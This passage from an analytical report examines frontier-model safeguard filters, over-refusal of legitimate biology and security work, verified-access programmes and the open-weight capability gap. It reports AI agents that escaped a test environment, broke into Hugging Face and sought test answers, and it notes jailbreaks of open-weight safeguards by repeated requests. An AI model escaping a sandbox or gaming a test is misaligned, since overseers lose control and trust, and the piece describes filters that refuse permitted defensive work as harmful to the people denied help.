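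The loss appears larger on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone but only 17.6% of those that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder. Long tasks also give the filter more chances to misfire. If an AI agent makes 50 requests in one job and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the job has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

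Users can work around a block they can see. Anthropic initially gave Fable 5 another restriction that they could not see, which weakened its answers to requests about building advanced AI models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust an answer that looked normal. Within a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters.

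### Biology after the August update

Biologists were by far the worst affected. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but no longer trusted that to be enough. In one test, its newest models outperformed AI systems built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells, but someone could try to use the same skill to design a dangerous virus.

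Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and narrowed the filter afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), its staff rewrote the rules defining allowed and forbidden content, asked outside experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms, help students and support doctors with clinical work.

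The remaining 15% matters much more to research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The filter had treated a student and a drug chemist much the same in June. By August the student had regained most of their access to Fable 5, while the chemist was still using Opus 5, the weaker model that now answered blocked biology requests.

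Anthropic's own tests give some idea of what that chemist was missing. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein designers, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and drug candidates still face years of trials. But if the results are even roughly right, the biology block kept a useful tool from laboratories with no intention of building a weapon.

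Progress since August has been slower than the announcements suggest. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) again reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August cut counted twice, because the Fable 5.1 system card says the biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November model, still warns that the safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models. Laboratories can apply for an exemption.

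### Fewer blocks on security work

Security staff have gained more from the newer models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. Some of this gain came from a policy change that lets any user have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The model is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, the form customers receive, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version.

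To measure how often its filters block purely defensive work, Anthropic also sampled security-related conversations from two older models, had a language model pick out the wholly defensive ones, and checked which of these each filter would have stopped. Fable 5.1's filter stopped significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but still more than the filter on Opus 5, which has weaker hacking abilities and a narrower margin. An automated attacker did about equally badly at getting past the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 filters. This suggests that Anthropic reduced blocks on defensive work without making the filter easier to bypass.

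Fable 5.2, released on November 9, seems to have continued the trend. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The 55% drop in blocked requests can't be multiplied with the 60% drop in mistakes, because they measure different things. Neither figure measures how often defenders get blocked today, since a 60% cut could take a rate from 5% to 2% or from 50% to 20%.

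### Hugging Face's attack logs

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with some of their refusals reduced. They had escaped from the test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face did not know this at the time. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to work out quickly what the intruder had touched.

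The security team first gave the log to frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and working exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The model took hours to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which would normally take days.

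Log analysis and incident response are both on Anthropic's benign list. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's filter or another company's made this mistake. The mistake is understandable, because an attack log consists largely of commands that a filter is trained to flag, and an attacker could paste in the same text and claim to be investigating it.

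The episode quickly led to an argument about regulation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American companies should not restrict tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argued that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the company was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

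It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and still finished its analysis in hours, and because it ran the model itself, no stolen credentials left its systems. But Hugging Face is unusually well prepared to run a large open-weight model at short notice. A hospital in the same position would probably have lacked the hardware and expertise to do so.

Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack. In a post for SANS, a security training organisation, he advised security teams to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one, since "an exception process is not a fallback". The advice is sensible and would cost a large company little. Following it also means that some defenders will do their most urgent work on models that no American developer monitors.

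### Company policy and government pressure

Anthropic, not any statute, chose the launch settings that drew most of the complaints. The August and September improvements were its decisions as well.

Government pressure led at least one company to tighten its safeguards. In late June Anthropic added a stricter cyber filter, built with the government's involvement, as part of the settlement that ended the export controls on its models. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Forlini reported that the administration also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber guardrails. The refusals at Hugging Face came about two weeks after Fable 5 returned with the stricter filter, but without knowing which models were involved, it is unclear whether government pressure was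 responsible.

This kind of pressure can make filters stricter even when officials never mention a threshold. A developer that could lose its whole market over one jailbreak has a strong reason to widen the safety margin, while the harm from overblocking falls on its users. The incentive is strongest when there is no agreement on which jailbreaks are serious.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for this, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners helping to develop it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

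- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If they find at the opening question that the attacker gains nothing, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

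A government that used the scale would have little reason to demand a stricter filter after a CJS-0 jailbreak, which would spare users the extra false positives. But the most important score requires a judgement about what attackers can already do, and a developer with a product to sell has an interest in judging that they can do a lot. The scale is an early draft from the companies it would apply to, and it would be more credible if a body such as CAISI or AISI did the scoring.

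### Blocking requests or releasing later

Anthropic's main defence of its broad filters is that the realistic alternative was a later release. Anthropic says that holding Fable 5 back until the biology filter was more precise would have delayed it for everyone by "weeks or months". The filter left biologists little worse off than that delay would have, since they would have gone without Fable 5 either way, and programmers and analysts could use it in the meantime.

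Because Anthropic launched without a more precise filter, biologists lost about two months of help with even the simplest questions. Rewriting the rules and retraining took several weeks and some expert advice. Anthropic could presumably have started that work earlier to have the filter ready by June, though it had already doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Lack of time is a fairly convincing defence for the blocking of health questions, which Anthropic fixed by August. It had become less convincing by November for professional biology, where researchers still needed an exemption.

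On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the decision from an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fable 5.2 remains available. The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve security and alignment. Amodei might extend that delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

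Almost everyone hindered by a broad filter on a new model works in biology or security. The release pause also holds up people such as accountants and translators, whose requests would never have triggered the filter. However, it prevents anyone from jailbreaking the new model through a public service while its filters are still weak.

No law or government order required the pause, but Amodei wants something similar to become law. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported his call for mandatory outside testing and for blocking the deployment of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under such a law, Anthropic's competitors would also have to wait for better safeguards. They can currently release a comparable model while Anthropic holds its own back.

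## Can verified access separate defenders and scientists from attackers?

Safeguard classifiers work from the text of a request, but an incident responder and an intruder can send the same text. Under verified access, the developer also checks who users are and what work they do, then applies fewer safeguards to approved users, gives them a stronger model, or does both. Anthropic and OpenAI run such programmes for cybersecurity and for biology. Their checks establish an applicant's identity fairly well but reveal much less about intent. Large American organisations can meet the conditions most easily.

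### Three degrees of differential access

Developers usually decide whether to restrict a capability by looking at the harm it could do. Under a policy of differential access, they also have to get the capability to defenders, so refusing dangerous requests is only half the job. Advocates of the policy describe three approaches:

- Promote access: the developer offers low-risk capabilities openly and encourages defenders to adopt them, for example through early access or subsidies.
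- Manage access: the developer offers riskier capabilities to users who pass identity checks, and monitors what they do.
- Deny by default: the developer gives the most dangerous capabilities to a few closely vetted defenders or, in the extreme case, only to governments.

The choice depends on how dangerous the model is, how well a defender could use it and keep it secure, and how many other people rely on that defender. Project Glasswing began close to denial by default, while later programmes mostly use managed access.

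Advocates concede that each approach has drawbacks. Open access helps attackers too. Managed access takes a lot of administration, may need technical controls that developers have not yet built, and deters some defenders. Denial by default leaves most defenders without the model. The hardest cases are organisations such as small hospitals and water utilities, because many people depend on them but they have few security staff and could easily lose control of an account.

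### How a check on the user changes the odds

Verification can make it much easier to justify a looser filter for the users it admits. In the hypothetical from the discussion of classifiers, 1,000 of a million security requests were malicious. Suppose a check admits the senders of 80% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the malicious ones. The verified users then send 799,200 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones, so about one request in 16,000 is malicious instead of one in 1,000. Among all users, the strict filter blocked 444 more legitimate requests than the looser one for each extra malicious request it stopped. Among verified users, it would block about 7,100 more.

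But the check stops a teenager with a false name more easily than an intelligence service with a registered front company and qualified staff. If the attackers who pass are on average more than 16 times as dangerous as attackers in general, the looser filter is harder to justify for verified users than for everyone else. The check also leaves out the senders of 199,800 legitimate requests, who still face the strict filter.

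### Verification for security work

OpenAI started earlier, launching a pilot in February 2026 alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it set out the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). According to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of that month's expansion, OpenAI intended to give access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

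The expansion came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive about defensive work. For instance, it would help users reverse-engineer compiled programs. Anthropic's public Fable 5.1 still does not scan compiled programs, which is a similar task. In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through the same programme and began rolling out a cyber version of it, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

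Anthropic originally ran two programmes. Glasswing members got Mythos, while other vetted security teams got ordinary Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber safeguards. Since October 6, a single Cyber Verification Program has offered all these models in three tiers. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
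|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids; the most severe techniques |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work, secure login | Evidence of a qualified testing team, background checks, controls on devices and networks | The Red Team controls and more, authority to test such systems, a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
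| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A consultancy that wants to use Claude for clients needs a separate approval for each service, and for now its clients may not prompt Claude themselves.

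These programmes matter to most security professionals because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic says nobody needs verification to review code, install patches or sort through security alerts. People who investigate malware or test defences for a living probably do need it.

Neither company publishes the share of applicants it refuses. Anthropic gave admission numbers for Glasswing but not for the programme that replaced it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether small firms fail the checks more often than large ones, or whether the checks stop anyone.

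### Verification for biology

Biologists have more at stake, because so much is still unavailable to them in public models. In September, Anthropic reported that outside laboratories had tested proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 targets, and nearly 50% of them attached. Protein designers typically achieve 10% to 15%. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but Anthropic routes professional biology questions away from it.

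| Programme | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists; at first only selected US organisations | Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional biology | Safeguards in other fields remain |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission includes biology research | OpenAI's main models for biology | Only the uses in the approved application |
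| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business contract; US university labs | Literature reviews, data analysis, experiment planning | Closer monitoring; no Research models |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | Frontier biology; the newest model for a limited set of them | Internal work only |

Anthropic built its programme with the US government. R&D World reported that the programme was still invitation-only in September. Life scientists could apply by late November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest restricted model.

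OpenAI has several overlapping access schemes, including one for GPT-Rosalind, its family of life sciences models. Buying a subscription does not give a laboratory access to these models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that an authorised member of the organisation applies, OpenAI reviews the intended research, and an owner or administrator then accepts the terms. OpenAI looks for public benefit and strong safety oversight. It gives no waiting times or admission figures for these models.

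The scheme for OpenAI's ordinary models requires less scientific distinction but a lot of administration. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. A drug company's lawyers deal with such clauses routinely, but a university might need months to agree to one, even if OpenAI approves the application in a week.

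### A bank, a bug hunter and a virologist

A large American bank usually has its own red team, staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, and can apply for Red Team Access for them. It can support its application with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, its listing in a registry of critical infrastructure, and the team's name, leader and size. It also needs proof of the team's skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and must confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The bank probably has all of this on file. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits for a decision.

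The bank will still face some obstacles. Any outside firm it hires to test its systems has to apply separately. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, it can't join yet without an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules. To test the systems that move money between banks, it may need Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. An American bank may not mind this, but a German bank would be telling a foreign government how it plans to attack its own payment systems.

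In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations it had selected. Mythos is now included in Defense Access, which independent bug hunters can apply for from a plan costing about $20 a month. Applicants submit a passport and perhaps a live selfie, and should hear back in two days. Bounty hunting is permitted as long as the researcher works independently rather than for a client.

Individual researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, so they can use Claude to confirm a vulnerability but not to develop a full exploit. Anthropic does not say exactly where one ends and the other begins. This restriction matters because a company is more likely to take a vulnerability report seriously if it includes a working attack. A researcher could set up a firm to apply for access. A small firm must normally have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, but a recent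 vulnerability credited to the firm can replace both requirements. A researcher whose past discoveries were all credited to them personally would need a new one credited to the firm to use this exception.

The virologist at a university in Brazil has the most difficulty. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but said that biologists and chemists would be limited to Opus models. Joining the Cyber Verification Program wouldn't help, because it relaxes only the cyber safeguards. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners, and the virologist can now apply, but the product page doesn't list which countries qualify.

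OpenAI's academic offer for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities. The virologist's university could apply if it had a business contract with OpenAI, or it could seek access to the ordinary models, which have no listed nationality requirement. In both cases the university has to act. Academics can also apply to OpenAI for sponsored access for biodefence projects, which might suit someone working on vaccines or disease surveillance. A virologist who studies how a harmless plant virus copies itself would have trouble presenting that work as biodefence.

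### Who is left out

Critics say that verified access favours large and American organisations. This was much more true of cybersecurity in April than it is now. An individual with a passport can get Mythos within days, and OpenAI planned from April to bring in state and local governments and smaller infrastructure providers. In its action plan, as TechInformed described it, OpenAI argued for giving many vetted defenders access under tighter controls instead of restricting the models to a small approved group. Six months later Anthropic had adopted much the same approach.

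The criticism still holds in biology. The US government helped design Anthropic's programme, American organisations entered first, and OpenAI reserves its academic plan for American universities. Developers have a reason for caution, since they can check an American university's registration and safety committee more easily than those of an institution they have never dealt with. But influenza and Ebola outbreaks often begin outside the United States, and the laboratories closest to them could make good use of the best models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

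Small organisations may struggle to get access even where nationality isn't a barrier. Defense Access requires multi-factor login, and an organisation must replace its API keys (the passwords that let its software call the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys and require a form of login that a fake website cannot capture. These precautions are sensible because a stolen account would give a criminal the same model. But a hospital with one overworked IT technician, the kind that ransomware gangs attack, may be unable to meet the requirements.

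Timing is also a problem, because even a two-day wait, which is quick for an application, is very slow during a break-in. The kind of log analysis that Hugging Face needed in July now falls under Defense Access, so a company in its position would have to be verified before the attack, and few small organisations will apply for access they hope never to use.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms go further and let it take any action it considers necessary, including ending access without a refund. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's cyber programme can try again after seven days with better evidence, but the published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company.

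That is ordinary for a commercial service, and a researcher rejected by one company can apply to another. Anthropic also publishes fairly exact criteria, including which certificates count, so applicants can see what they lack. OpenAI uses identity checks partly to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. These points are a better defence against the charge of favouritism than against the charge of unaccountability. As the strongest models become standard tools, losing access could end a penetration tester's contracts or delay a laboratory's project, and the company that made the decision would also judge whether it was fair.

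Government involvement provides some outside oversight, as in the reviews for Specialized Access, but the only government involved is the American one. Companies could make a more modest improvement, without revealing much to attackers, by publishing how many applications they refuse, by country and size of applicant, and letting an independent reviewer look at disputed refusals.

### Real credentials, hidden purposes

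An attacker can defeat verification by stealing an approved account or by getting one legitimately and misusing it. Anthropic's rule on keys limits theft by making a stolen key stop working within a week, and the limits on users keep down the number of accounts that could be stolen. Restricted models may still be hard to contain. The trade publication VKTR carried a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch.

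Misuse by people with real credentials is harder to prevent. In September, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, described scientists who had concealed their locations and their work. One had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

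An identity check would probably have stopped the automatically generated account. It would have been less useful against the virologists, who could have shown real degrees and employers. A military connection doesn't prove bad intent either, since armies also develop vaccines. In biology, the people best able to misuse a model have much the same training as those who would benefit most from it.

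Developers therefore have to keep monitoring users after approving them. Fifty questions about a virus over a month could reveal a purpose that a single question may not, so by default Anthropic retains Mythos users' inputs for 30 days. Some banks and drug companies are reluctant to leave unpatched flaws or unpublished molecules on someone else's servers. Anthropic is preparing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and still runs the automated checks. Until that system is ready, Anthropic is letting some cyber customers keep their existing exemptions.

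### Giving defenders the patch instead of the model

Some defenders could benefit from a frontier model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from letting users steer a model. A product can run Mythos in the background and return only a list of flaws with suggested patches, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic put Mythos into its own code scanner in August and began working with security companies to build it into theirs. OpenAI took the same approach that month, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

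Verifying security suppliers is the most promising answer for the small hospital, which already buys its security from an outside company. A supplier that has been verified once can protect hundreds of customers without any of them having to pass a background check. An attacker could still use the product to find flaws in someone else's code, so it has to check that customers own the code they submit. Anthropic says its scanner is for code that the customer owns.

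Open-source maintainers can get similar help for free. In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects regular scans by its strongest models. It also began offering engineers and research to organisations that protect power, water and transport systems. A separate fund has $35 million in model credits for groups that help maintainers secure their code. The credits address the problem better than more scanning alone because some will pay for patching, but they cover computing rather than the time volunteers spend reviewing each patch.

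A government or a trusted company could also keep the most capable model to itself and use it to run test attacks for others. A water utility, for example, would get a report on how an advanced attacker could break in, but would not need access to the model. Whoever ran the tests would need each organisation's permission and many skilled staff, so this would suit a few hundred critical organisations better than hundreds of thousands of small ones.

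None of this transfers easily to biology. A company can hand over a software patch as a finished result, but a virologist wants to ask follow-up questions and would have little use for a product that returned only approved answers. The designs biologists might receive, such as a protein that binds to a virus, can also be sensitive themselves.

Another option is to relax the safeguards on a slightly weaker model for a larger group of scientists. On Anthropic's own protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the gap is similarly small on other biology tasks, a scientist with an unrestricted Opus would lose little by not having Mythos. But an unrestricted Opus would then also be nearly as useful as Mythos to someone designing a weapon, so Anthropic could not safely vet its users much less strictly.

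## Do limits on closed models hold attackers back?

Filters, identity checks and restricted releases apply to closed models. An attacker who can download an equally good open-weight model can ignore them, while defenders who fail the checks lose the help they wanted. According to this view, known as the substitution argument, limiting a closed model hinders some defenders and delays attackers only until the next good open-weight model is released.

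### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers and defenders can use the same model, so the advantage depends on which side adopts it faster and uses it better. He expects that to be defenders, because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which lets them check it before release. Defenders may also have more to gain, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they like with traditional methods, as companies learn when they pay for a penetration test.

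Attackers can also use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind closed ones, and can strip out their safety training and retrain them for hacking. Saxe thinks a model modified this way can be more useful to an attacker than a closed model, and that attackers are unlikely to rely on a service whose staff watch for abuse and block it. Saxe therefore wants developers to make their best cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, while still monitoring for misuse and responding to it quickly.

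Most criminals don't belong to a skilled team, which weakens the point about such teams. A strong model might do the most damage by giving these criminals skills they lack. Saxe replies that AI has been able to write convincing phishing messages for years without transforming crime. That is somewhat reassuring, but writing a phishing message is much easier than breaking into a network unaided.

Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Uren wanted governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into tightening security. Both authors wrote around the end of June, when the best open-weight models were still clearly weaker than Mythos Preview.

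### How many months behind?

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the older closed model whose scores a new open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The low end of the 2026 range came from 70 short hacking tasks and the high end from simulated networks.

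The same month, AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

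In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. The company's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put it level with Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). The reporters Baptista and Chen describe a timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. So attackers using open-weight models in summer 2026 probably lagged much further in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

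In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) used Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The index's emphasis on exploit-writing may be why their October estimate is at the top of AISI's range.

The newest result, from December 8, is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that Moonshot's latest open-weight model matched Mythos 5, released in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. These differences mean little with so few attempts, so the two models are best treated as equals. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

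| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model or models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August) | The closed frontier on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October; weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

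Saxe's "few months" is therefore about right. But open-weight models do not seem to be catching up quickly, since AISI concluded in December that the gap with closed models had "broadly held". Closed models have also kept improving. By early December, two newer OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete.

The estimated gap between open-weight and closed models is shorter for general ability than for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. That figure isn't specific to hacking, so it shouldn't replace the cyber estimates.

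### Why testers switch the safeguards off

AISI and CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on the American models before comparing them with Kimi K3. Otherwise a refusal would have counted as a failure, and the scores would have measured how strict the filters were instead of how well the models could hack. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

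The published gap therefore compares an open-weight model with a version of Mythos or GPT that the public can't get. That comparison is right for predicting when a frontier capability will be available to everyone without protections. It is less useful for judging what a criminal can do today, which depends on whether the filters on closed models work. If they do, the criminal's best tool may already be an open-weight model, and the gap measures how much ability the filters withhold. But a criminal who gets past the filters with a jailbreak can use the frontier model itself, so the gap offers no protection.

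Evidence on how well the filters work comes mostly from Anthropic. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this result. But AISI also found the safeguards on open-weight models easy to defeat. Its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by repeating the request a few times.

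The tests probably understate how capable open-weight models would be in a determined attacker's hands, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them and nobody retrained them for attack, which Saxe expects attackers to do. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, which made the attacks easier.

### An invented example: 1,000 flaws and six months

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can discover 1,000 flaws in widely used software. Under restricted access, selected defenders fix 12% of the remaining flaws each month, so about 464 are left after six months, when an equally good open-weight model appears. Under wider access, more defenders have the model and fix 20% a month, so about 262 are left after six months, but attackers have the model from the first day.

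Comparing 464 with 262 leaves out what attackers do in the meantime. We can include this by counting "flaw-months", where one flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month to attackers who have the model. We also assume that everyone fixes 20% a month once the open-weight model is out.

| | Restricted access | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws left after six months | 464 | 262 |
| Flaw-months during the first six months | 0 | 3,689 |
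| Flaw-months afterwards | 2,322 | 1,311 |
| Total | 2,322 | 5,000 |

Restriction wins easily, but only because attackers in this version can do nothing without the new model. Real attackers have older open-weight models and some jailbreaks. Suppose these make them 60% as dangerous as the new model would. Under restriction, flaws stay open for 4,463 flaw-months during the first six months. Weighted at 60%, these count as 2,678, which brings the total to 5,000, the same as under wider access. If attackers are already more than 60% as dangerous, wider access is the better policy.

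In this model, the break-even point is the slower fixing rate divided by the faster one, so rates of 12% and 20% give 60%. If wider access raised the fixing rate from 12% to only 14%, attackers would already have to be about 86% as dangerous before wider access became the better choice.

The length of the head start doesn't affect the break-even point. If the open-weight model arrived after three months instead of six, restriction would save at most 1,593 flaw-months instead of 2,678, but the break-even point would still be 60%. The objection that restriction gains only a few months is therefore about the size of the benefit, which might be too small to justify the work of vetting thousands of users.

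Saxe would probably dispute a different assumption, that wider access gives attackers full use of the model. If monitoring limited attackers to about a quarter of the model's value during the six months, wider access would still be the better policy, even if restricting access would have kept them from getting any value from it.

Actual fixing rates vary by type of software. Among companies with their own security engineers, Mosk's comparisons suggest that access to Mythos Preview raised disclosures by between 40% and 120%. If wider access raised fixing at the excluded companies by as much, the break-even point for their software would be about 71% with a 40% increase and 45% with a 120% increase. Volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so wider access would barely raise their fixing rate. For their software, restriction would be better unless attackers were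 already almost fully equipped.

How dangerous attackers already were also depends on the kind of attack. Open-weight models were probably far below any of these break-even points for the most severe exploits in July, when Kimi K3 managed none of the 41. But they may well have been above those points for ordinary break-ins at badly maintained companies. Restricting Mythos Preview in April was therefore easier to justify as protection for browsers and operating systems than for small firms that still use default passwords.

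The example is also too optimistic because it counts a flaw as closed once someone fixes it. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

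### What documented attackers have used

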